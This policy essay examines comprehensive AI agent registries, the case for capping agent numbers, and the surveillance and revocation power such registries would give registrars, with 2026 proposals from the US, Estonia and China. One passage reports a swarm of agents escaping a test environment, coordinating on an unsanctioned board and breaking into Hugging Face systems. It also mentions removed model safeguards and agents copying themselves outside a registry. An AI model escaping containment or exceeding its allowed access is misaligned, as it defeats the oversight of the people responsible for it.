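# Surveillance and Power-Concentration Risks of Comprehensive AI Agent Registries

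## What an agent registry is and why some want a complete one

An AI agent registry is a list of AI agents that ties each one to the person or organisation it acts for. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals with little supervision by taking actions such as buying, writing, booking or running software. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) compares earlier language-model chatbots to a "copilot" that writes something when asked, and agents to an "autopilot" that takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out.

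Researchers and governments have proposed several agent registries since 2024. Most are meant to identify who is responsible when an agent does harm. A more ambitious idea is to use a registry to limit the number of agents, so that they do not displace people from their work and erode their influence. Such a limit works only if the registry covers almost every agent, and whoever runs a registry that complete can learn a great deal about people and obstruct what they do.

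### One principal, one agent, ten sub-agents

Suppose a woman called Ruth has an agent handle her household business, including paying her gas and electricity bills. She asks it to arrange a trip to Lisbon for her sister's wedding, and it starts ten more agents to help. Six look for flights, three compare hotels and one checks whether her passport will still be valid. Each runs for less than a minute, reports back and stops. The first agent then buys a ticket from an airline and pays through Ruth's bank.

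Ruth is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The word comes from the law of agency, in which a principal agrees that someone else will act for her and under her control. The ten helpers are sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of a task. Chan, Ezell and colleagues pointed out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that an agent can make sub-agents by calling copies of itself, and that nobody had a method for telling when this had happened.

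All eleven agents may run on the same underlying model, which serves millions of other people at the same time. Ruth's agent and her neighbour's are separate instances, meaning running copies that each have their own history, memory and tools. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to the processes on a computer, where one program can be open several times at once. The boundary between instances is partly a matter of convention. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, treat a chat session as roughly one instance, but by their definition, asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer creates another.

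You could defensibly say that Ruth used one agent that evening, or eleven, or a few more because two of the flight searches had to start again. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a more serious version of the same puzzle. A household agent makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and some of the copies bring in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the door, because the agents had used a defence contractor's network along the way. By then several of them no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the original and its copies were one agent or eighteen. An investigator looking for the responsible human can tolerate some vagueness about the number, as long as every copy can be traced to the right household, but a legal limit on the number of agents can't work with that vagueness, because the count is what the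 law regulates.

Suppose Ruth's agent has an entry in a registry. The registrar is the body, public or private, that admits agents and can remove them. The airline and the bank are checking parties, which means they check that an agent has an entry before they deal with it. Revocation means withdrawing the entry, after which checking parties refuse the agent. A cap is a legal limit on the number of agents, in total or per principal. If the law allowed Ruth five agents at a time and counted sub-agents, her agent could have started four helpers that evening instead of ten. A registry is complete when it covers nearly every agent in use, so that agents outside it cannot do much.

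### Three aims of registration

People who want agents registered want it for different reasons, and the reasons call for different registries.

The most common reason for wanting a registry is accountability after harm. Someone hurt by an agent usually sees only the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom meets a persona and has no direct way to trace it to the operator. Arbel and his co-authors call the remedy "thin" identification, which means tying each AI action to a human principal, and they compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts a real case. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported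 that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The evaluation group METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

That attack did lead back to an owner. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) worry about future attacks in which a malicious operator covers its tracks or an agent with no principal runs itself on poorly monitored computers. But the operators most worth tracing have the least reason to register, so a registry will cover them only where businesses such as banks and cloud companies require registration.

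Another aim is trust between strangers. An airline selling to Ruth's agent would like to know beforehand that a real person is behind the purchase and can be made to pay. Chan, Wei and their co-authors argue that businesses will deal more readily with agents bound to a legal person, much as passengers get into strangers' cars because the ride-hailing company has checked who the drivers are. The 2026 proposal from Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu uses a pseudonymous number that, like a licence plate, means little by itself but lets a registry trace the agent to a principal. A business may ignore the number, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for more, such as how much the agent may spend.

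The remaining aim is to limit the number of agents, using the registry to count them. The technical literature on agent identity mostly does not address this aim. Chan and colleagues state in the infrastructure paper that they do not discuss how such systems could help with diffuse effects "such as widespread unemployment". The closest proposal, in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), is to set hard limits on how much agency developers may build into a system, by analogy with emission standards. A regulator could enforce those limits by testing one system at a time, but such tests would not show how many agents there are in a country.

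### Why only a cap needs nearly every agent

Even a partial registry can improve accountability and trust. If six in ten agents are registered, people harmed by those six have somebody to sue, and everyone else is in the same position as before. Gaps matter even less for trust, since an unregistered agent simply meets more suspicion, which disadvantages its principal. Those who made the early proposals also assumed that partial coverage would be useful. Chan and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on IDs, recommended "limited experimentation" and suggested that financial services might slow down requests from agents that show no ID, while still letting those agents in. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would require more identification as the stakes rise. A person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop, and under their plan an agent would likewise have to provide more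 identification before it opened an account, rented AI chips or synthesised biological material.

A cap on the number of agents also fails if many agents are unregistered. If a country allows ten million agents and has exactly ten million in its registry, but thirty million more run outside it, the country has four times as many agents as its law permits, even though every entry is accurate and every registered agent is traceable. The cap itself adds to the number of unregistered agents, because anyone refused another agent has a motive to run it unregistered. People can also evade a per-person limit by using false names. Ruth could register five agents as herself and five more under an invented name. This is a small Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to get around a per-party limit. Preventing it requires checking the principals as well as the agents.

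Accountability would also gain from full coverage, and some of its advocates have asked for something close to it. But a registry covering seventy per cent of agents would still help trace much of the harm, whereas a cap that binds seventy per cent of agents may hardly limit the total. Agent IDs, as the infrastructure paper notes, are useful only if other parties can recognise them, but this requires enough airlines and banks to read the IDs, not every agent to carry one.

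### The reason for a cap

The argument for limiting the number of agents starts from how easily they can be copied. Training a bookkeeper takes years, while copying a bookkeeping agent takes seconds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about computer systems capable of experience, lists ease of replication among the factors that could make the population of such systems grow quickly, and the point holds for agents whether or not they experience anything. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that agents, unlike the machines that took over physical labour, can displace cognitive work across the white-collar professions. Together, these suggest that enough copies could push people out of the roles that gave them income and influence, without violating anyone's body or property. A human bookkeeper could lose her clients one by one, each for a lawful and sensible reason,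 and have nobody to sue. On this view the harm comes from the number of agents, so the law should limit that number. Whether the harm justifies a cap is open to dispute, and *The Agent Economy* proposes other remedies, including service zones reserved for humans and a progressive tax on agents' earnings.

### From identifiers to bills, 2024 to 2026

The idea of identifying agents is only a few years old. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan, Ezell and their co-authors presented at a conference in June 2024, examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It argued that the side effects of these measures should be understood before any was adopted. The paper on IDs appeared the same month. It describes an ID as a unique string that refers to one instance, together with a set of attributes, which might include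 past incidents or safety certificates. The attributes could also link an "ancestor" instance to the "descendants" it creates, so that an investigator who found one of Ruth's flight-searchers could trace it back to the agent that started it.

That October, in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), the law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield called for compulsory registration. She observed that a worker must show identification to take a job and a company must register a name and an address before it trades, while an AI agent could "set up shop wherever and whenever" it liked. She proposed that agents taking part in online transactions should have to register, and that anyone dealing with one should have to verify the registration, as employers and banks already do for people and firms. She granted that it would be difficult to decide what counts as a distinct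 instance, but thought the law could manage it because it draws artificial boundaries all the time. Hadfield also quoted Mark Zuckerberg's forecast of "more AI agents than there are people", so the number of agents was a concern from the beginning, but she asked for somebody to hold responsible and did not propose a limit.

Progress after that was slow. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was still too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. The proposals of 2026 are more detailed, and some are looser than Hadfield's first one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent an identifier and full registration adds a bond and a procedure for settling disputes. Hadfield also seems to have softened her position. Her August 2026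 plan with Hendrycks and Wu makes verification optional for the other party, whereas in 2024 she wanted it required of everyone.

Governments have also begun to require or propose registration. The European Union already requires it for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems. In the United States, a Senate bill of July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission register companies that provide agents to consumers. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on November 12, 2026 that would let people register an "agent code" linking them to software that acts for them. An earlier version allowed several agents per person, but the government cut this to one each initially, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). This limits how many agents a person may register, not how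 many they may run. No law in force anywhere appears to cap the number of agents, so a complete registry built to enforce such a cap remains a proposal.

### Watching people and stopping them

One danger of a complete registry is that it could be used to watch people. Ruth's bills, her trip and her choice of hotel are delegated activity, meaning things she does through agents. If every checking party consults the registrar before dealing with her agent, the registrar can record whom she deals with and when. Estonia's plan shows how closely accountability and observation are linked. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) presents the plan as a modest extension of the country's existing system for letting one party act for another. *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the plan's purpose is to let the government track decisions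 made by AI systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a record of what an agent did for Ruth also shows what she did through it.

The other danger is that the registry could be used to stop people from doing business. Under the AI AGENT Act, the Federal Trade Commission could deregister providers that break the rules, and Senator Warner's office (2026), which drafted the bill, presented the power to "quickly curtail" products as one of the bill's merits. In a partial registry, that power is ordinary consumer protection, and a person whose agent loses its entry can find another way to do business. A complete registry is designed to leave no other way for an agent to act. If the registrar revoked Ruth's entry, by mistake or on purpose, the airline, the bank, the gas company and every other business that checks the registry would turn her agent away on the same day. She could then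 do only what those companies still let customers do in person.

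## What a registry must record to enforce a limit on numbers

How much a registrar could learn about Ruth, or do to her, depends on what the registry holds. Nobody appears to run a registry that enforces a cap, but researchers have built agent registries for other purposes, and most of the parts would be the same. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes one in enough detail to follow an entry from beginning to end. People use it for security, to decide which agents may contact theirs. A central service called the Provider acts as the registrar.

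### From enrolment to removal

The cycle begins when the principal enrols. A SAGA user supplies an email address, a password and a certificate from an outside authority, and an external identity service confirms that the user is human. The Provider then keeps the email address, the certificate and a scrambled version of the password. Enforcing a cap requires even less information. To hold Ruth to five agents, the registrar must know that she has not already enrolled under another name, but it doesn't need to know who she is. Her name, address and national identity number would still be convenient, because they are the usual way to catch duplicates and would let the registrar send her a fine.

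Ruth then registers her agent. A SAGA entry holds the agent's name, owner, device, network address, several cryptographic keys and a list of who may contact it. *MAGIQ* (2026), a newer design meant to withstand quantum computers, similarly binds each agent to a user, a device and an IP address. Other agents need the address to make contact, but the registry doesn't need it to count agents. For that, an entry needs a unique number, a mark showing whether the agent is live and, if the cap is per person, a link to the same person's other entries. Regulators may want much more. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, sketches an "agent card" that could list the agent's tools, its goals, the sector it works in and even the people it has dealt with.

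A registry needs to mark which entries are live agents to enforce a cap on their number. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines open agent registries on three blockchains and finds that most registered identities are placeholders with no working agent behind them. Those registries do not distinguish placeholders from live agents. A cap would give people an extra reason to reserve entries they were not using.

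If a cap counts copies and sub-agents, then when Ruth's agent starts ten helpers, somebody must add ten to her tally and subtract each one as it stops. The tally does not require a record of which agent started which, but that record would be useful to an investigator. An agent ID proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers calls for tracking the genealogy of agents that exist for anything from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. The shortest-lived agents would be hard to register in time. SAGA's Provider took 213 milliseconds to register an agent, so a 20-millisecond helper would have stopped before its registration was a tenth complete.

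Unreported copies are a bigger problem for counting than for security. When an agent in SAGA copies itself without registering the copy, the copy has the original's identity and keys. Syros and colleagues regard this danger as contained, because the copy can do nothing that the original could not. But a registrar trying to enforce a cap would count the original and its copies as one agent, however many copies there were.

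The next step is a check at the point of use. When one SAGA agent wants to contact another, it asks the Provider, which consults the recipient's rules and issues a one-time key. The recipient exchanges that key for a token that works until a set time or for a set number of requests, and the two agents communicate directly until it runs out. The Provider therefore sees who contacts whom, and roughly how often, but not what they send each other. To enforce a cap, such a check only has to confirm that the entry is valid. An airline could confirm this from a certificate that the registrar signed yesterday and that expires tomorrow, without contacting the registrar. A live query catches a revocation immediately, but it also gives the registrar a record of who asked about whose agent, and when.

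Entries also have to expire, because agents crash or their owners forget them, and nobody reports it. Without expiry dates, Ruth's five places could fill up with agents that stopped months ago. Each renewal shows the registrar that the agent was still in use, so a shorter expiry period gives the registrar a more accurate count and a more detailed history of each agent's use.

Removing an agent frees its place under the cap. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, retiring an agent withdraws its authority, so nothing can run as that agent again. The system also retires its sub-agents, starting with the deepest, but keeps the agent's memory until a separate step deletes it. To enforce a cap, a registrar would also need to retire sub-agents, or those of a revoked agent might keep working uncounted. Once they had all stopped, the registrar could delete the agent's entry, but would probably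 prefer to keep it. As Chan and colleagues point out, an agent's effects may appear long after it has stopped, which is a reason to keep logs just as long.

### What counts as one agent

Every step so far assumes that the registrar can tell one agent from two, and an agent from other software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts software as an agent only if it works in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. By that test, a helper that tries one airline after another is an agent, while a helper that looks up a passport rule in a single step is not. A developer facing a cap could remove many helpers from the count by redesigning them to work in single steps.

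Even software that clearly qualifies as an agent is hard to count. *L3M* can fork an agent, which means starting a new one from any point in another's log, with the record up to that point. Suppose Ruth's agent forks on Tuesday so that one copy can deal with the hotel while the other finds a wedding present. Both have Monday's log, and it isn't obvious which should keep the original registry entry. If somebody combines their notes on Friday and stops one of them, the count presumably drops back to one, although no work has been lost. Pausing also makes counting difficult. If paused agents don't count, Ruth can keep fifty and run five at a time, but if they do, idle agents use up her places under the limit.

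*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) considers similar cases, such as an agent that gets a new model, or one memory copied into two processes. It defines an agent by its lasting identity, memory and code, rather than by any one model or chat session. That definition suits somebody who wants her assistant to survive a change of phone, but under a cap, several processes working from one shared memory might count as one agent. The law could instead count running processes, which would give eleven for Ruth's evening, but then one long process could do ten jobs in turn and count once. Whatever unit the law picks, people will arrange their agents to use fewer units, and the amount of work that agents do may hardly fall.

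Arbel and colleagues look for a more principled way to tell agents apart and explain why this is hard. They argue that if the law is to influence agents through penalties, it must treat them as separate where their goals differ. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. A registrar would struggle to find out which, because researchers understand little of what goes on inside a model, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

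### A registered company instead of a count

*How to Count AIs* proposes registering a legal entity and leaving the agents inside it uncounted. Arbel and his co-authors call this entity an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued under its own number. Ruth would set one up and give its master key to her agent. The agent could then issue limited tokens to its helpers, so that one could compare hotels without spending anything and another could spend up to $100. The airline would check the token's signature and limits, but it would not need to know whether the agent that pays is the one that asked for the price.

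Arbel and colleagues expect the boundaries between agents to emerge on their own. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and the A-corp holds both, so an agent with the master key has good reason to share it only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that share keys carelessly will lose their assets and fail, so each survivor should behave like a single agent with coherent goals. This prediction rests on an analogy with human firms, but human firms with divided management can last a long time.

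A national registry would list each A-corp, its owners and the public keys needed to check its signatures. It could also publish what each agent may do, for example that its authority is limited to $10,000 or ends on a certain date. In an ordinary sale, the credential identifies the A-corp and need not reveal the owner. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank discloses who the customer is only if legally compelled. An investigator could follow the signatures from a helper's token back to the master key, and from there to Ruth. It is less certain that the arrangement would hide her from the airline, because the same proposal requires A-corps to disclose their owners and calls for any change of ownership to be publicly recorded. If anyone can search those records, the airline could use the A-corp's number to look up her name.

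A cap on the number of agents would be hard to enforce on A-corps because their design deliberately leaves that number out. According to Arbel and colleagues, the design works without any human knowing how many AI entities an A-corp contains. A limit of one A-corp per person would be fairly easy to check, but one person could still run a thousand agents under it. The closest their article comes to a cap is suggesting that voters might tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. Assets or computing power might be easier to measure than agents, but limiting them would be a different policy from limiting the number of agents.

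### A total cap and a cap per principal

Suppose the law fixes a national total of 250 million agents. The registrar issues that many places and then stops. It has to make sure that nobody uses one place for two agents, but it does not have to know who holds each place, just as a central bank can count the notes it prints without tracking who has them. False names cannot raise the total, but they can affect who gets the places, as can money. If the registrar auctioned the places, a few large companies might buy most of them, which people worried about displacement would be unlikely to welcome.

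A cap of five agents per person would give a country of 50 million people the same total and spread it evenly, provided that each person enrols only once. Sybil attacks then become the main threat. If one person in a hundred obtained ten extra identities and registered five agents under each, the country would have 25 million more agents than the law allows, an excess of 10%.

Open registries suggest how easily one principal can obtain many identities. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agent on a blockchain by something like an account address, and anyone who pays the fee can open more accounts. Opening one common type costs about eighteen times as much as an ordinary transfer, which may deter a hobbyist but not a business. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports widespread Sybil-style manipulation of agents' reputations on all three blockchains it covers, and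 recommends limiting influence per principal instead of per address.

Somebody then has to establish who the principals are. Syros and colleagues state that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks, but they assume that an outside service has verified each user as human. That check doesn't establish that a user is new to the registry, so a person with two email addresses might pass it twice. The scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* ties principals to national identity systems, which should exclude duplicates, though only within the registered population. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of World ID, which issues one credential to each person after a biometric check. It adds that such guarantees hold only as far as people cannot resell or share the credential and automated agents cannot generate it. Under a cap, anyone with no use for agents could sell their five places. To prevent such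 sales, the registrar would have to keep checking that the person who enrolled still controlled the agents.

Companies also make the limit harder to enforce, because founding one lawfully creates a new principal. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form a company without disclosing its owners. To stop a firm from getting around the limit by founding fifty more, the registrar would need to know who owns each of them. It might also need staff numbers, since a limit that suits one person would be far too low for a hospital.

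A country that caps the number of agents must also decide which agents count toward the cap. When Estonia's prime minister announced the plan to give agents digital identities, Gizmodo asked whether it would cover agents that people in Estonia deploy, agents that Estonian firms develop or agents that handle data from inside the country. The registrar would have to collect different information in each case.

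### How much traffic a cap would create

In a country of 50 million people with five agents each, the registry would have 250 million standing entries. If each agent started 20 sub-agents a day and the registry had to record those too, it would receive 5 billion reports a day, or about 58,000 a second.

Existing technology could probably handle the load. Arbel and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates for websites and answers more than 4 billion status requests a day, though answering a request is easier than creating a record. If every start required a full registration, which takes 213 milliseconds in SAGA, about 12,000 registrations would be in progress at any moment. If each start took only about 1.5 milliseconds, as SAGA's check at first contact does, fewer than 100 would be in progress.

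The volume depends heavily on what the law counts:

| What reaches the registrar | Reports a day | Average per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every start and every stop of a sub-agent | 10 billion | 116,000 |
| Every start of a sub-agent | 5 billion | 58,000 |
| Each person's highest number of agents running at once, sent daily | 50 million | 580 |
| New main agents only, if each lasts a year | 685,000 | 8 |

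Renewing all 250 million entries daily would add about 2,900 messages a second. Renewing them hourly would add about 69,000 a second, more than all the sub-agent starts would produce.

Exempting sub-agents, as in the last row, makes the registry much smaller but greatly weakens the cap. Arbel and colleagues quote the developers of Kimi K2.5, who advertise that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. At that rate, Ruth could lawfully run 500 sub-agents under her five registered agents, and the country could run 25 billion.

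Yet a cap may not require reports of every start. If each sub-agent runs for one minute, 5 billion starts a day mean that, on average, only about 3.5 million sub-agents are running at once, less than 2 per cent of the standing entries. A limit on starts would need these reports, but for a limit on agents running at once, they would mostly describe sub-agents too brief to affect the total. A legislature worried about large swarms could instead ask for each person's daily peak, which would cut the traffic a hundredfold and leave the registrar with one number per person per day.

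### Who would enforce the cap

Model providers, the companies that run AI models for their customers, are best placed to count agents, because the agents run on their systems. They might not need to store much. Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring from keeping logs, and list usage limits among the rules a company could enforce as requests arrive. A provider could refuse Ruth's sixth agent while storing only a running total. But Ruth can open accounts with three providers and run five agents on each. To enforce the limit across all three, the providers must either share their totals or check with the registrar, and either way somebody ends up with a combined record of her agents.

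Cloud companies rent out computers on which customers run their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that these companies could spot large deployments by their use of computing power and ask the customer for proof of compliance. Five agents on a rented machine would not use enough computing power to stand out. To count them, the cloud company would have to inspect what the machine is running or trust the customer's figure.

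Banks, websites and others that check credentials would catch unregistered agents when they try to do business. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to present credentials for significant transactions and businesses to check them. They doubt that businesses would check voluntarily, since some would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The penalties they suggest include joint liability for businesses that fail to check and exclusion from the financial system for unregistered agents.

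They also say that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. That promise would be hard to keep under a cap. Chan and colleagues observe that an agent can use a website as a person does, and the business may then not notice that it is dealing with an agent. They consider remedies such as better tests for telling humans from software and proof of human identity for high-risk actions. An airline that had to keep out every unregistered agent might end up asking all its customers to prove they were human, including those who have never used an agent.

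Checking parties also miss agents that don't deal with outsiders, and this matters a good deal for displacement. An agent that does a company's bookkeeping or drafts its reports may never present a credential to anyone, even though it does the kind of work that a cap is supposed to protect.

The largest gap comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private hardware without a model provider or cloud company seeing the agents start. Agents run this way are good enough to be useful. When Syros and colleagues ran some of their test agents on a downloaded model, using a single data-centre chip, one email task took 44 seconds, compared with 27 on a commercial cloud model. Developers could train models to identify themselves, but users might remove that training. Arbel and colleagues point to a downloadable OpenAI model from which users have already removed most of the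 safeguards. A registry can make such agents less useful by shutting them out of banks and shops, but it cannot count them unless somebody monitors private computers, which would be much more intrusive than the registry itself.

### Which data come from the cap itself

If everyone obeyed the law, a cap of five agents per person would need no registry, because people could count their own agents. A cap on the total number of agents would need only a running tally. Neither cap would require recording names, devices, purposes or lists of contacts.

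To verify compliance with a cap, the registrar needs to know which entries are live. If the cap applies per principal, it also needs a way to link each principal's entries and rule out a second enrolment. If sub-agents count, it needs to know how many each principal has running. The registrar may not need to know who anybody is, since cryptographers have proposed ways to count people without identifying them.

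The rest follows from the method of enforcement. The registry records names and addresses because identity documents are the easiest way to rule out duplicates and because the registrar wants to be able to punish violators. Live queries produce the record of which businesses Ruth's agents deal with. Family trees of agents help an investigator trace a helper, but they aren't needed to count agents. A legislature could leave out much of this and still have a cap, if it accepted slower revocation and more cheating. But it would face pressure to collect more, because each time people got around the limit by selling places, founding companies or passing an agent off as a human customer, the obvious remedy would be to gather more information about the people involved.

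## What the bills, policies and proposals of 2026 would record

The registration schemes of 2026 differ most in what gets an entry. A bill in the US Senate would register the companies that supply agents. A Chinese policy document describes something closer to a directory of agents, and a paper from November proposes registering individual agents and tying each one to a legal person. A scheme with finer-grained entries would be more useful for enforcing a cap, but it would also hold more information about people like Ruth.

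### A registry of companies

The AI AGENT Act is mainly a competition bill. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that agents could let online platforms control what people do, much as recommendation algorithms already let them control what people see. A shopping agent owned by a shop will probably favour that shop. The bill would give users of large platforms the right to send an agent of their choice, and the platform would have to admit it on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent's provider would have to register.

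The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents can access large platforms. A provider is any entity that operates or offers at least one agent, so a single entry might cover ten agents or ten million. Two other documents from the senator's office suggest that the agents themselves would be registered. A press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes "an FTC registry for trusted AI agents", and a guide to the draft, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, states that only agents registered with the FTC could use large platforms. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* more accurately describes a list of companies that sell agent software. A person who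 rents an agent from one of these companies would not have their own entry in the registry.

The draft also counts people who run their own agents as providers. If Ruth's neighbour downloads an open-weight model and has it shop for him on a large platform, he has to register with the FTC himself. The registry would then name him but not Ruth, even though he went to some trouble to avoid depending on a company. The drafters probably just wanted their safety duties to reach every agent, but the result would include a federal list of private citizens who run their own agents.

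The FTC would mostly decide what an entry contains. The draft allows it to accept self-attestation, in which a provider vouches for its own compliance. The FTC or an outside certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certifier may not belong to any single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. Its approval creates a presumption that the provider is complying, which the FTC can rebut with evidence.

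The provider would hold a more revealing record. Each agent must keep a real-time record of what it does for its user, show it to her on request, and delete it if she says so. The draft also bars providers from using her data for advertising or profiling. Ruth's flight to Lisbon would appear in her provider's log, not in the FTC's registry. But the FTC would regularly assess compliance and would enforce the act with its existing powers, which include demanding documents from companies. The draft also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, to find or develop standards for records of agents' actions that can be audited, presumably by someone other than the user.

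The FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties, and all the provider's customers would then lose their agents' right of access to large platforms. That makes deregistration a poor way to target one person, unless that person runs their own agent and so is their own provider. The risk of abuse depends partly on how independent the FTC is from the president. Platforms could also refuse an agent if its provider was unregistered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud or if its user had withdrawn consent. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could then appeal to the FTC. The draft includes no such appeal for a provider that the FTC deregisters and leaves the procedure to the agency. Administrative law would presumably allow a challenge in court.

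Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, as S. 5051. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced version confirms most of these points: providers register before they get access, the FTC can deregister them, outside bodies can certify them, and platforms must report refusals, which the FTC can review. The details about self-attestation and about people who run their own agents come from the June draft alone. The law firm's summary points slightly the other way on people who run their own agents, since it describes the bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from other companies. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill appears to have gone no further, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early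 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Even if the June draft passed, its registry could not enforce a cap on agents. The draft gives each user a right to appoint "1 or more" agents, with no upper limit. It counts users only when the FTC calculates a fine, because each affected user is a separate violation. It covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers a month, which almost certainly leaves out Ruth's gas company. The draft forbids an agent to hand its authority to another company's AI without the user's express permission, but it seems not to restrict copies run by the same provider, so her ten helpers would not appear anywhere. Platforms could limit how much traffic an agent creates, for example by charging for one that checks a price thousands of times an hour, but that would not limit the number of agents.

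The bill has agents enter a platform through a separate "door", where the platform can check and revoke their access. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not address an agent that takes over the user's browser and uses the website as she would. Such an agent could do the same shopping without going through the registry.

The bill could still make a later cap easier to put in place. NIST would have 180 days to identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status, and for revoking its authority in real time. A registry of individual agents would need the same standards. To create such a registry, a future Congress would have to add an entry for every agent and link it to a user, but businesses might already have the software to check those entries.

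*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, proposes a different response to worker displacement. It presents the AI AGENT Act alongside a bill that would deny AI data centres a tax break for five years and put the money into a fund for retraining workers and helping employers keep them. The framework states that the fund is not meant to discourage the use of AI. Another bill in the package would create a public registry of frontier models, the most advanced ones, which wouldn't count agents either.

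### A directory for an "intelligent internet"

On May 8, 2026, three Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued their Implementation Opinions on AI agents. One item, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for exploring agent registration platforms as part of a future "intelligent internet" on which agents deal directly with one another. The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help others find them and publish what each can do. They would also hold information about developers, deployment methods, technical protocols and compliance certificates.

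This sounds like a cross between a telephone directory and a product catalogue. The item doesn't mention principals or specify who would have to register, who would run the platforms or who could remove an entry. It also doesn't say whether Ruth's agent and her neighbour's would get separate identities if both used the same service. The document's opening, which Sinocism published in both languages, describes agents as "an important form of artificial intelligence products and services". One entry per product therefore seems the more natural reading, and such a directory would reveal a lot about developers but very little about users.

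Another item, more relevant to surveillance, calls for exploring the use of blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in "key application scenarios". The agencies want this to prevent serious harm from agents that misbehave, but such records would also expose users. The text does not connect this tracing with the registration platforms. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* does, reporting that the authorities "plan to build" a national platform that would give agents digital IDs to ensure traceability. That may turn out to be right, but the text promises only to explore the two ideas separately.

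The Opinions come closest to compulsory registration in sensitive sectors and key industries, where regulators are to decide which uses of agents are permissible and apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. Geopolitechs expects these stricter rules to cover agents for medical diagnosis, financial risk control and court work, and everyday office and entertainment agents to be governed mostly by self-assessment, reporting and platforms' own rules. A travel agent like Ruth's probably belongs in the lighter category. A recall would work much like deregistration under the American bill, since it would withdraw a product from everyone who used it.

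The Opinions are guidance more than law. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the official English report, calls them "guidelines" and mentions neither penalties nor an effective date. The three agencies that issued the Opinions ask officials only to explore registration, so companies have no registry to join yet, and any filing requirements depend on other laws and standards. The guidance still matters in China, because the agencies are powerful and companies have good reason to anticipate what they will later require.

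Some accounts nonetheless describe the Opinions as enforceable. Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, reports that they became one of "two binding regulations" on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, July 15 is the effective date of the other regulation, a set of measures on AI services that imitate human personalities, which five agencies published on April 10. The two documents are easy to confuse, since the same three agencies helped issue both, and at least one lawyer, Zhao, grouped them together as July 2026 developments.

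Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records further guidelines, dated July 1, for organisations that deploy or use agents. Binding rules may follow, because the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

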